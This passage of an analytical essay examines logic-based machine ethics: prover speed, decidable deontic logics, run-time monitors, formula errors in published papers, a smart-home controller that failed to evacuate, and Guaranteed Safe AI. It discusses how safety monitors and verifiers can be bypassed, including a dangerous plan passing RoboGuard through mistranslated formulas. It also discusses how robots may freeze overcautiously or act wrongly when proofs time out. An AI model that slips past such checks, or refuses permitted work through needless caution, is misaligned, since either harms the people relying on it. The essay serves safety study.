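The lack of a soundness proof is a smaller worry than incompleteness, because an independent checker can check each proof that ShadowProver returns and reject any bad ones. When the program returns "fail", there is no proof to check. If the prover misses proofs that exist, a robot that needs proofs of permission will be overcautious, and a robot that applies F1 will overlook prohibitions.

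According to the same paper, a reasoner should find the most ethical action available, as well as reach a verdict on a single action. If there are ten candidates, this can require ten proof searches and a comparison of the results.

### From 39 formulas to four million

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published run times for their two trolley simulations, in which the agent can throw a switch or push a person. They used one program to simulate what happens with and without the action, which supplies the figures for F2, and ShadowProver for the other conditions. They report 0.57 seconds for F1, F3a and F3b in both scenarios together, which the table divides equally. The last row gives the distance a car covers in the total time at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second:

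| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating no action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F1, F3a and F3b | 0.285 s | 0.285 s |
| F4 | 0.490 s | 0.055 s |
| Total | 2.48 s | 1.74 s |
| Distance at 50 km/h | 34 m | 24 m |

Simulating the action alone takes as long as the car takes to travel 11 to 16 meters. An attentive driver who reacts in one to one and a half seconds covers 14 to 21 meters before braking, so the program was slower than a person, but not hopelessly slow. The driver's time also includes seeing the danger, while the program was given a description of the tracks. If each moment in the simulation lasted one second, the trolley would reach the switch after three seconds, and the program would reach its verdict half a second earlier.

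These times are for research software from 2017 that nobody had tried to make fast enough for a car. If it were ten times faster, a car would travel only about three and a half meters while the software found the proof in the switch case. Even the original speed would be enough for most decisions on a hospital ward, where a patient can wait two and a half seconds for a pill.

How the time grows with the number of formulas matters more. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a robot's ethical code, general axioms and local axioms would together contain "no more than four million formulas", about 100,000 times as many as in the trolley simulation. With that many formulas, the switch verdict would take almost three days if the time grew in proportion to their number, and over 800 years if it grew with the square of their number.

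The number of formulas is a poor guide to difficulty, so neither figure is a forecast. Modern provers are good at selecting the few axioms that a proof is likely to need and leaving out irrelevant ones, such as the floor plan of the hospital cafeteria when the query is about the drug for bed 4. With a good selection, a query over four million formulas might be as easy as one over 40. A problem with only a few formulas can also be too hard for any prover to solve in a lifetime.

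However, selection helps only in the search for a proof. If a prover ignores 3,999,900 formulas and still proves its goal, the proof is valid, but if it finds no prohibition, one may still follow from a formula it ignored. The law of inertia makes this worse, because a robot that assumes things stay as they were must also be sure that it has not overlooked an axiom about something that changes them. Selection therefore makes four million formulas manageable, but it is unsafe for F1 and F3b.

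Bringsjord and colleagues thought computers could already reason fast enough over sets of this size. Their evidence was a 2004 test in which three systems answered 100 exam questions on introductory college chemistry. The test is weak evidence that a robot could reason fast enough to act. The systems took about 2, 5 and more than 12 hours, so even the fastest averaged over a minute per question. After improvements, the fastest took 9 minutes, or about 5 seconds per question, but the slowest took about 27 hours.

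The sets of formulas were also much smaller. The team with the fastest system counted 345 axioms for answering questions, along with several hundred concepts, relations and individual facts. The slowest system had roughly 100 times as much knowledge as either of the others, which partly explains its run time, but it still had far fewer than four million formulas. The test showed that logical systems could answer difficult questions they had not seen before, which was impressive in 2004, but not that they could answer them as quickly as a nurse.

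### Logics that always return an answer

One remedy is to use a less expressive logic in which the search for a proof always ends. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* does this for the intensive-care example. It starts with standard deontic logic, in which "it ought to be that P" means that P holds in every ideal world reachable from the actual one. It then translates the formulas into a description logic, one of a family of decidable logics for describing classes of things and their relations. "Ought P" becomes "everything to which this world has the relation r is P". The axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden becomes the requirement that every world has the relation r to at least one world.

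A further translation produces input for the prover Hyper. To find out whether code O* guarantees the best outcome, the researchers test whether all the rules and O* can be true while a permitted world lacks that outcome. Hyper shows that this is impossible, so O* guarantees the best outcome. Further tests show that it is possible for the other three codes, so they do not. In a decidable logic, a procedure can establish that a guarantee fails as conclusively as it can establish that one holds.

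Hyper needed 0.048 seconds once its input had been translated. Including the translation, it needed 2.596 seconds, about the same as another reasoner, Pellet, which needed 2.548 seconds. The short version of the work, *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, reports only the two longer times. The car would travel two-thirds of a meter in 0.048 seconds and 36 meters in 2.596 seconds, so it matters when the translation happens. Engineers can translate an ethical code once, before the robot starts work, so that only new facts about the ward would need translating on the spot.

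The same method can test whether a code is consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be proved from it. The researchers tried it on a puzzle about theft with the same structure as Chisholm's: someone ought not to steal, does steal, ought to be punished if they steal, and ought not to be punished if they don't. Hyper found one formalization contradictory in 0.03 seconds, not counting translation. In a second formalization, the ban on stealing was enough by itself to imply a duty to punish a thief. This is a warning sign, because it would imply a duty to reward the thief in the same way. Overseers would want to know about either problem before a robot used the code.

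This version of the hospital example gives up considerable expressive power. It treats "R1 ends life support" as an indivisible sentence, and its logic has no times, beliefs or intentions, so it cannot express the doctrine of double effect. A decidable logic can also still be slow, since description logics can take exponential time in the worst case.

Lyon and van Berkel wrote procedures for deontic "sees to it that" logics that return a proof if the formula is valid and a counterexample if it is not. They say the Rensselaer group's 2005 implementation neither constructed explicit proofs nor explained failed searches. Overseers may find a counterexample more useful than a proof, because it describes a situation in which the robot's action would be wrong. They can see from it which fact is missing, which they can't learn from a search that times out.

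*From Actions to Obligations* (2026) presents a logic of knowledge, actions and duties in which one can rewrite every formula as an equivalent one without the obligation operator. The rewriting goes piece by piece, with separate rules for duties about negations, knowledge, other duties and so on. A prover for the remaining language can then handle questions about obligation without special rules. Whether this saves time depends on how long the rewritten formulas are, and in related logics they can be exponentially longer than the originals.

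A completeness proof also lets us draw conclusions from what a program fails to derive. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) defines when an event causes a fact and implements the definition in answer set programming, a method that computes the consequences of rules over a finite set of things. Roughly, an event directly causes a fact if the fact was false before it, becomes true because of it, and stays true until the moment in question. The paper proves that the program derives every such cause and nothing else, so if the program does not list an event as a cause, it isn't one under this definition. ShadowProver still lacked this kind of proof in 2019. The proof concerns a question close to F4, whether a harm brings about a good.

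Govindarajulu and Bringsjord objected that earlier work on double effect in logic programming was too limited to handle intentions and beliefs, which need operators that apply to whole formulas with quantifiers. The objection is fair for robots that reason about what others believe, but a robot that hands out pills may seldom need to do so.

In 2013, Guido Governatori and others devised a deontic logic that computes two kinds of permission in polynomial time. An action has weak permission, as in F1, if no rule prohibits it, and strong permission, as in the 2006 proposal, if a rule explicitly allows it. Because the computation always finishes quickly, weak permission no longer depends on a timeout. But the logic's rules contain only simple sentences and their negations, so someone would have to write a separate rule for each case that a single rule with a quantifier could cover.

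### Doing the work in advance

Engineers can also let the prover run for a week before the robot enters the ward. They might prove a general theorem that giving drug d to x is permissible if x is a patient, a doctor has prescribed d for x, the prescription is in force, and no recorded medicine reacts with d. At the bedside, the robot only has to substitute H2 for x and the painkiller for d and check the four conditions, which takes a tiny fraction of a second however long the theorem took to prove.

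The theorem helps only when its conditions hold. If the hospital database is down, the robot cannot establish the fourth condition and has to search for another proof or stop. Engineers could try to cover every situation separately, but 20 yes-or-no facts produce about a million situations. At two and a half seconds each, one computer would need a month for them all. With 30 facts, it would need 85 years.

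Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe several broader questions that one could ask in advance. One is whether an agent in a given situation will satisfy the doctrine with every action at all times. Another, which a hospital would most like answered, is whether it will do so in all situations. Their version of DCEC cannot express this second question because it has no quantifier over situations. The model-checking groups can ask something similar because they examine every state of a finite model, but their checks for three tasks took days.

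A robot at the bedside could also save time by having a planner or a remote computer find the proof. That system would send the robot an action with a proof that it is permissible, and the robot would run only a proof checker. Computer security researchers call a similar arrangement proof-carrying code. The sender doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects invalid steps from any source. But the robot must confirm that the proof's premises are still among its own axioms. If the doctor has cancelled a prescription since the proof was written, for example, a proof that relies on that prescription no longer justifies the action.

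This arrangement suits the permission rule but not F1. A sender can supply a proof of permission, but generally cannot supply a document showing that no proof of prohibition exists, unless there is a counter-model small enough to send.

### Filtering actions as the robot works

A run-time monitor is a program that checks each action just before the robot performs it. The double-effect layer of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could work this way only if the prover finishes within the monitor's time limit. If a car's software chooses a movement ten times a second, a check that takes 2.48 seconds is about 25 times too slow.

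Monitors can be much faster if they evaluate a description of the situation instead of searching for a proof. A computer can check whether a modal formula is true in one given finite model in time proportional to the size of the model and the formula. Checking whether the formula is valid requires considering all models, which is the PSPACE-complete problem. RoboGuard, the guard for robots controlled by language models, benefits in a similar way because its final step checks one plan against formulas it already has.

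A monitor is faster than a prover, but it treats anyone missing from its map as absent. A prover with incomplete axioms would instead fail to prove that nobody is in the way.

A monitor that rejects an action also needs a replacement for it. For a car, this could be a gentle stop in its lane that engineers have analyzed in advance and the car always keeps ready. Slower reasoning can then continue in the background, and if it times out, the car performs a known maneuver instead of its controls freezing. Of all the remedies, this combination fits a fast machine best. It also differs from the 2006 proposal, since the robot needs no new proof for most of its actions.

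### What AI theorem proving changes

In 2026, AI systems proved research-level theorems, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the proofs. The objection that machines are too weak to find difficult proofs is therefore much less convincing.

These systems search offline, though. They can try many approaches, discard the failures and run for as long as their owners will pay, and nobody is harmed if a proof arrives two days late. A robot with two seconds to decide has none of these advantages. It also needs a different kind of proof. A research proof may depend on a new idea, while the proof about bed 4 needs a handful of obvious steps and the right few facts out of perhaps millions.

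The new provers are therefore most useful for work that engineers do in advance. They could prove general theorems about a hospital's code, look for contradictions in it, and attempt the soundness and completeness proofs that Govindarajulu and colleagues left for later. They could also verify the proof checker and the software that blocks unproved actions. Engineers would not have to trust the AI's proofs, because Lean would check them. They would still have to express DCEC and the hospital's code in Lean, and confirm that the theorem the AI proved is the one they meant.

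Some of the benefit may extend to robots at the bedside. A small trained model could guess which axioms a proof needs, or write the whole proof at once, and a checker could confirm it in milliseconds. Under the permission rule, a bad guess only wastes time. Under F1, if the model's guess leaves out the prohibition, the robot is free to act, just as it is when the prover is too slow.

Better search cannot get around the theorem of Church and Turing, which applies to trained models as much as to any other program. An AI that has solved famous problems may report that it looked for a prohibition and found none. This would be better evidence than the same report from SNARK, and people might reasonably rely on it when the stakes are low. But a robot that acts on such a report is relying on the AI's track record, which the demand for proof was supposed to replace.

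## What a proof establishes when the axioms may be wrong

A robot with accurate sensors and a fast prover can still do wrong if its axioms are wrong. Suppose someone proves P from a set of axioms Φ in a sound logic, one whose rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. Then P is true in every situation in which all the axioms in Φ are true. If an axiom that the proof uses is false, P may be true or false, and the proof does not establish which.

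One can make the condition explicit by moving the axioms into the conclusion. If the proof uses axioms A₁ to Aₙ, then classical logic also proves the following from no axioms at all:

(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → P

By itself, the computer establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, it can show that if patients may receive the drugs that doctors prescribe for them, a doctor prescribed this drug for this person, and the other premises are true, then the robot may give the drug. People have to vouch for the premises.

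### Bad codes and obedient robots

The 2006 method works with any ethical code, so it enforces a harsh one as strictly as a kind one. In the intensive-care example, the utilitarian code J leads to a death in three steps:

1. Suppose J.
2. Then R1 ought to end H1's life support: ⊙(R1, term).
3. The robots meet their obligations, so R1 ends it: Δ(R1, term).

This proof is as valid as the one that leads from O* to the best outcome, and a proof checker would accept both.

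The overseers can check a code against the ranking of outcomes, but people write the ranking too. If an administrator who cared only about costs gave the top mark to the outcome in which R1 ends life support and R2 delays the medication, the same query would select J*. The comparison can reveal a disagreement between a code and a ranking, but not a mistake that people made in both.

Both proofs also depend on the assumption that the robots do what they ought to do, which Bringsjord and colleagues call "natural and key". It is a dangerous axiom to give to the robots themselves. Suppose R2's pump jams and H2's medication is late. R1 learns of the delay and adds it to its axioms. But O* and the assumption of obedience together imply that R2 sees to it that the medication is not late, so R1's axioms now contradict each other.

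### When the axioms contradict each other

Chisholm's surgery puzzle produces a contradiction without any broken machine. As before, s means that Jones performs lifesaving surgery and t that Jones tells the patient that the surgery will take place. The first four lines are the axioms, and the rest follow in standard deontic logic:

1. ○s. Jones ought to operate.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient.
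3. ¬s → ○¬t. If Jones doesn't operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient so.
4. ¬s. Jones doesn't operate.
5. ○s → ○t. This follows from line 2 by axiom A2.
6. ○t. This follows from lines 1 and 5.
7. ○¬t. This follows from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬○¬t. This follows from line 6 by axiom A3, and it contradicts line 7.

Two more steps make the contradiction dangerous. Let X be "R1 may end H1's life support":

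9. ○¬t ∨ X. This follows from line 7, because a true statement joined by "or" to anything else is still true.
10. X. This follows from lines 8 and 9, because line 8 rules out the first alternative.

The argument works whatever X means, so X could also be permission for any other action, or a prohibition of it. Jones's failure to operate on one patient therefore lets R1 prove that it is permitted to kill another.

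If the axioms are inconsistent, a prover that searches long enough will find a proof that a forbidden action is permitted. Provers often find a legitimate proof first when there is one, but a forbidden action has no legitimate proof of permission, so any proof must rely on the contradiction. A resolution prover is especially likely to find one, since it adds the negation of its goal to the axioms and searches for a contradiction. Engineers can detect the problem by checking whether the proof used the negated goal. If it didn't, the axioms are inconsistent by themselves.

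What the robot does next depends on its rule for acting. Condition F1 of the formal doctrine of double effect requires that nobody can prove a prohibition, and contradictory axioms prove every prohibition. A conflict between axioms therefore has the opposite effect from a timeout:

| Problem | Robot that needs a proof of permission | Robot that acts unless there is a proof of prohibition |
|---|---|---|
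| The prover is too slow | Freezes | May do something forbidden |
| The axioms conflict | May do anything | Freezes |

Testing the code for consistency before the robot starts work would not be enough, because lines 1 to 3 are consistent and a contradiction arises only when Jones doesn't operate. But the overseers could also check in advance whether the rules imply facts about what people do. Lines 1 and 2 yield ¬○¬t, and with line 3 this implies s, so the rules alone "prove" that Jones operates. Ethical rules that imply such facts are faulty, because a duty is no evidence that anyone will perform it.

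Rewriting the rules within standard deontic logic doesn't help much. Changing line 3 to ○(¬s → ¬t) removes the contradiction, but line 1 already implies both this new line and ○(¬s → t), because any statement of the form "if Jones doesn't operate, then …" is true whenever Jones operates. The rules would then recommend silence and telling equally, and neither recommendation would give Jones a duty if he has failed to operate.

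The remedy in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is to attach a condition to every duty. With σ for the situation, Jones's duties become:

- O(jones, now, σ, s): in this situation, Jones ought to operate.
- O(jones, now, s, t): if Jones operates, Jones ought to tell the patient.
- O(jones, now, ¬s, ¬t): if Jones doesn't operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list no counterpart of axiom A2 that would combine the first two duties into a duty to tell. So the derivation stops before line 6, which correctly leaves the duty to keep silent as the only duty about telling whose condition is met.

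The remedy still has a gap, in the rule that turns duties into intentions. If Jones believes σ and correctly believes that σ makes it a duty to operate, the rule implies that Jones intends to operate. But suppose Jones has decided to go home. Adding the true statement that Jones does not intend to operate produces a contradiction, and the robot can again prove anything. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded in 2006 that their method did not cover situations in which someone has already done wrong. A safer design would apply the rule only to the robot doing the reasoning, since its engineers can at least try to make the rule true of it.

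### When a formula does not match its English

A prover can find a contradiction. It can't find a formula that is consistent but means something its author didn't intend. The two best-known papers from the Rensselaer group contain four such mismatches:

| Formula | Meaning of the English text | Meaning of the formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Code J* (2006) | R1 ought to delay H2's medication | R2 ought to delay it |
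| Code O* (2006) | Under O*, O also holds and R1 keeps life support on | By the usual conventions, O* alone implies neither |
| Condition F1 (2017) | Nobody can prove that the action is forbidden | Nobody can prove that the action is permitted |
| "Is a means to" (2017) | Remove the formulas that mention whatever the harm involves | Keep only those formulas |

The mismatch in J* is a harmless slip in the English, since the formula in Bringsjord's slides of the same year also has R2.

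The mismatch in O* affects the paper's main result. The paper prints the formula without brackets, as O* → O ∧ O* → ⊙(R1, ¬term). Logicians usually read ∧ before → and group a chain of arrows from the right, which gives:

O* → ((O ∧ O*) → ⊙(R1, ¬term))

On this reading, O does not follow from O*, so neither robot acquires a duty and nobody can prove the best outcome. The English wording requires O* → (O ∧ (O* → ⊙(R1, ¬term))), and with this formula the published proof works. Bringsjord and colleagues clearly meant this formula, because their sample input for a theorem prover goes straight from O* to R1's duty.

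The extra ¬ in F1 would be the most dangerous of the four if a programmer copied it. As long as the axioms are consistent, the printed condition accepts every provably forbidden action. The version rendered from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's source file also contains the ¬, so it is not a scanning error. Their two trolley simulations probably could not have exposed it. The axioms they describe neither forbid nor permit throwing the switch or pushing P3, so both actions would pass with or without the extra ¬. A third test with an explicitly forbidden action would have exposed it.

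The formula for "is a means to" subtracts the wrong set. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define ⊗(Γ, θ) as the formulas in Γ that mention none of the things in θ. To find out what would happen without P3, one should reason from ⊗(Γ, {P3}). The printed definition instead uses Γ − ⊗(Γ, {P3}), which contains only the formulas that mention P3. These would hardly be enough to derive that the trolley kills P1, so P3's death would not count as a means and the push would pass F4. The published program rejected the push, which suggests that its code follows the English description rather than the printed formula.

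All four are probably presentation errors, and none shows that the group's software is faulty. But its members are specialists in formal logic who were writing a few dozen formulas for publication. A hospital would need many more formulas, and the people checking them would often know less logic.

### The bat and the window

The definition of "means" also has a flaw that correcting the formula does not fix. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord intended one effect to count as a means to a later one if the later effect would not occur after removing every formula that mentions anything involved in the first. In their example, throwing a stone at a window is a means to breaking it because the window would not break without the stone.

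The next example is someone who hits a window with a bat. The hitting involves both the bat and the window, so the definition removes both, and the window doesn't break because there is no window. The definition gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The stone example has the same defect, since throwing a stone at a window also involves the window.

The defect could give the wrong answer in a hospital. Suppose a painkiller first makes H2 drowsy, which is bad, and then comfortable, which is good. A doctor would call the drowsiness a side effect. But both effects involve H2, so the definition removes every formula that mentions H2. The event calculus normally assumes that a state does not hold unless something has started it, so without those formulas H2 is not comfortable. The drowsiness therefore counts as a means to the comfort, and F4 forbids the drug.

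The verdict can change if an engineer describes the same benefit as the end of H2's pain. The test is then whether H2 would still be in pain without the formulas about H2. H2 would not, because nothing would have started the pain, so the benefit doesn't depend on the drowsiness and F4 allows the drug. This problem doesn't arise in the trolley cases because the person who dies is never one of the people saved. In medicine, the same patient usually bears the harm and receives the benefit, so the problem would arise every day for a hospital robot.

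### A house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher describe a similar failure in a system they helped to build. Their program Juno, which can apply several ethical theories, was using the doctrine of double effect to control a smart home during a fire at night. The researchers expected Juno to turn on the lights so that people could see, and then to start an evacuation, but it did not.

The model contained two values, −1 for having the lights on, because they consume electricity, and +10 for people being safe. The sum is +9, so the benefit far outweighed the cost. But the program also traced causes:

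1. Turning on the lights causes the lights to be on (−1).
2. Because the lights are on, people can see.
3. Because people can see, they leave the house.
4. Because they leave the house, they are safe (+10).

A bad effect was therefore a means to a good one, which the doctrine forbids. Juno applied its rules correctly, and a proof that it did so would have been valid. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully understood what those rules implied.

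Juno's developers could not agree on a solution, but they now lean toward making the use of electricity a separate consequence of having the lights on, so that the −1 no longer lies on the causal path to safety. This repair changes only the model, since the lamps in the house use the same electricity as before. It may also be incomplete, because the doctrine, as the paper formalizes it, requires at least one intended consequence with a positive value. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, the intended consequences are that the lights are on and that people leave the house, and neither has a positive value. People's safety has a positive value but is not listed as an intention.

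### What to verify when people disagree

Ethicists disagree about the right answer to many dilemmas, so nobody can verify that a machine always gives it. A popular response is to have the people affected state their values, inspect the rules and approve them, and then to treat the system as correct by definition. Dennis and Fisher object that many people would have approved the smart home's rules without noticing that the home would leave them in a fire.

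They propose verifying two kinds of property. One is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which usually means that it always chooses the least bad option according to that theory. They verified that a robot following Asimov's laws breaks the third law only when every alternative breaks the first or the second. People who reject Asimov's laws can still accept this result, because it doesn't depend on whether the laws are good.

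The other kind of property concerns whether the rules are right, and it uses scenarios where people agree on the answer. For the smart home, the researchers tried to verify that it always evacuates in a fire, by day or night and whatever else is true. For an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing, they checked that it uses a public road only if no empty field is available. Even ethicists who disagree about trolley problems would probably accept both requirements.

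This is a sensible way to work around disagreement, and it would have exposed most of the mistakes described above. Examples of such checks are testing F1 with an obviously forbidden action and asking whether the doctrine allows an ordinary painkiller. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values as explicit rules could repeat these checks while it works and report any rule that conflicts with standard ethics. But the method only covers scenarios somebody has thought of, and it doesn't help with dilemmas about which people disagree.

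Overseers who can't agree on a code could also require a separate proof from each of their codes. A robot that acted only when every proof succeeded would never do anything that any of the codes forbids. The codes would have to stay separate, because combining J* and O in one set of axioms gives R2 both a duty to delay H2's medication and a duty not to, from which a contradiction follows. Even with separate proofs, R2 would have no permitted choice about the medication, because either choice would violate one of the codes. The method does work for actions that no reasonable code forbids, such as bringing a patient a glass of water, and these are the large majority.

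### Proofs about programs and physical machines

Even if the axioms are good and mean what people think they mean, there is still the question of whether a proof about a program can establish anything about the machine that runs it. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces such proofs back to Alan Turing, who proved a small program correct in 1948. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that the practice confuses algorithms, which are logical structures that one can prove statements about, with running programs, which are physical causes whose physical effects no proof can guarantee. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

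The article angered computer scientists. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published the article, objected that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, which had never aimed to give an absolute guarantee of correctness. This is a good defense of ordinary program verification, but it is less useful to anyone who promises, as the Rensselaer group sometimes has, that a correctly built robot cannot misbehave.

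Ladkin (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, tried to refute Fetzer with a trivial counterexample. Every program provably meets a specification that allows it to do nothing or anything at all, and no hardware failure can change that. Patrick Graydon replied in the same exchange that nobody cares about such a proof. The counterexample defeats the claim that no program can ever be proved correct, but Graydon also has a point, because the specification excludes nothing. A hospital robot whose ethical code permits every action would be provably ethical in the same empty sense.

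In his 2015 reply to Fetzer, Bringsjord accepted as a "seminal insight" that real-world causes are messy and unreliable, but argued that Fetzer's position refutes itself, like using a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. The charge has some force, because anyone who checks Fetzer's argument does so with a brain, which can also fail physically. If physical fallibility made proofs worthless, it would make Fetzer's argument worthless too. But Fetzer can answer that an argument only needs to be convincing, while a guarantee must exclude failure. Read that way, his position is consistent and leaves the everyday value of proofs intact.

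Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives a more practical answer. Physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models, and the models are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues came close to that claim when they rejected testing as a basis for trust.

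The developers of the operating system kernel seL4 have verified all its functions, yet they still test it. According to Paulson, they test code that the proofs assume is correct, configurations that the proofs don't cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to check that its interface is what they intended. These last tests look for the same sort of mistake as in the smart home, where the software met its specification but the specification was wrong.

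A proof about a program can reveal faults that no reasonable number of tests would find. An experienced driver can try out a car on a dry road and predict fairly well how it will climb a hill, but software is less predictable. If cars were like software, Paulson writes, one might drive beautifully and then explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Paulson adds that the bugs researchers found in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, were in its unverified parts.

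The proofs about a kernel depend on fairly few unproved assumptions, mostly about the processor and some low-level code. For a robot that gives injections, engineers need separate evidence about the pumps, the syringes and the pharmacy's labels.

### Axioms that people can inspect

Logicists have a strong reply to the charge that a proof is only as good as its axioms. Every method of controlling a robot depends on choices that may be wrong, and in logic those choices are written down. If R1 ends H1's life support under code J, investigators can identify the formula that required this. A patients' group could have objected to that formula before R1 entered the ward. With a neural network trained on examples, there may be no single item to object to.

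Bringsjord and colleagues describe their work as in the spirit of Gottfried Leibniz, who hoped that philosophers would one day settle controversies by calculating. Calculation can narrow a dispute between supporters of J and O but can't settle it, since each code implies its own verdict. Once both sides accept the proofs, they no longer have to argue about what either code would lead to, only about whether R1 should take one life to save five.

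This reply is convincing only if people read the axioms. Bringsjord and colleagues expected ethical codes to be fairly short, but they allowed for up to four million formulas in total. A person who checked 1,000 formulas a day would need about 11 years to read that many. The ethical part may be short enough to check, but the doctrine of double effect shows that an innocent-looking formula elsewhere, about causes or values, can reverse a verdict. Overseers would do better to inspect consequences as well as axioms. For example, they could use the prover to search for a situation in which the robot may end life support without authorization, and finding one could teach them more than a month of reading axioms.

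Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their approach is "impotent" where nobody can state a code. They say it would be unfair to expect it to work for any robot in any environment, and that one can only expect it to regulate behavior that is open to ethical analysis. The concession is honest, but it covers only cases in which there is no code, and leaves out the more common case in which people have a code, can state it in plain English, and are mistaken about what it implies, as the builders of the smart home were.

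### Language models as translators

In 2006, specialists were expected to translate the ethical code into logic by hand. Language models can now do much of this work, which makes it cheaper but gives people a new reason to check the results. Ravichandran and colleagues found with RoboGuard that a dangerous plan can get past provably correct software if a language model has written the formulas badly.

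Translation errors are easy to overlook because a wrong formula can look very similar to the right one. Take the rule "a nurse must approve every dose". It has two possible translations:

- ∀d (Dose(d) → ∃n (Nurse(n) ∧ Approves(n, d))). Each dose has some nurse who approves it.
- ∃n (Nurse(n) ∧ ∀d (Dose(d) → Approves(n, d))). There is one nurse who approves all the doses.

Suppose the hospital means that any nurse may approve a dose, but the model writes an axiom requiring one particular nurse to approve them all. The robot then stops giving drugs when that nurse's shift ends. If the hospital instead wants one nurse to see all the doses and notice dangerous combinations, but the model's axiom accepts approval from any nurse, two nurses could each approve a drug without noticing that the two are safe alone but dangerous together.

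Logic can help find such errors. Engineers could have two language models translate each rule separately, then use a prover to check whether the translations are equivalent. If they are not, a model finder can describe a situation in which they differ, such as one where two nurses have approved one dose each. Hospital staff can then decide whether the rule allows this, without reading any formulas. The method fails if both models misread the rule in the same way, which is likely if the English is misleading. It also can't detect a mistake in the rule that was translated correctly.

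### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues revived the demand for proof and extended it to AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

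The parts correspond closely to those of the 2006 proposal. The world model replaces the general and local axioms, the specification replaces the ethical code, and the verifier replaces the theorem prover. But Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees, so a proof might show that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million, rather than that an action is permissible.

The words "according to the world model" invite the same objection as before. Paulson, who defends verification, writes that all models are wrong, "or at best, cannot be shown to be right". The effect on a quantitative guarantee is easy to calculate. Let ε be the chance of harm that the proof allows if the world model is adequate, and δ the chance that it is inadequate. Then:

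P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the bound is just over one in a hundred. Doubt about the model contributes 10,000 times as much to the bound as the risk that the proof covers. Even if a better verifier reduced ε to one in a billion, the bound would hardly change. AI systems that prove difficult theorems therefore help reduce ε, the smaller term.

A supporter can reply that a world model can allow for everything that might plausibly happen, rather than predict what will. The model for a hospital robot could assume that anyone nearby may step in any direction at up to three meters per second. Reality will rarely fall outside such a model, so δ can be small, and when it does, sensors can often detect this and make the robot stop. This is a good reply for collisions, but it requires a slower robot, since the robot must always be able to stop before reaching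 anyone who might step in its way.

The reply is weaker for the safety specification. Engineers can measure how fast nurses walk and add a margin, but they have no similar way to measure how far a definition of "harm" is from what people mean by the word. The nearest equivalent to a margin is to forbid whatever any plausible definition of harm would forbid, which would include every injection if one of those definitions were broad enough.
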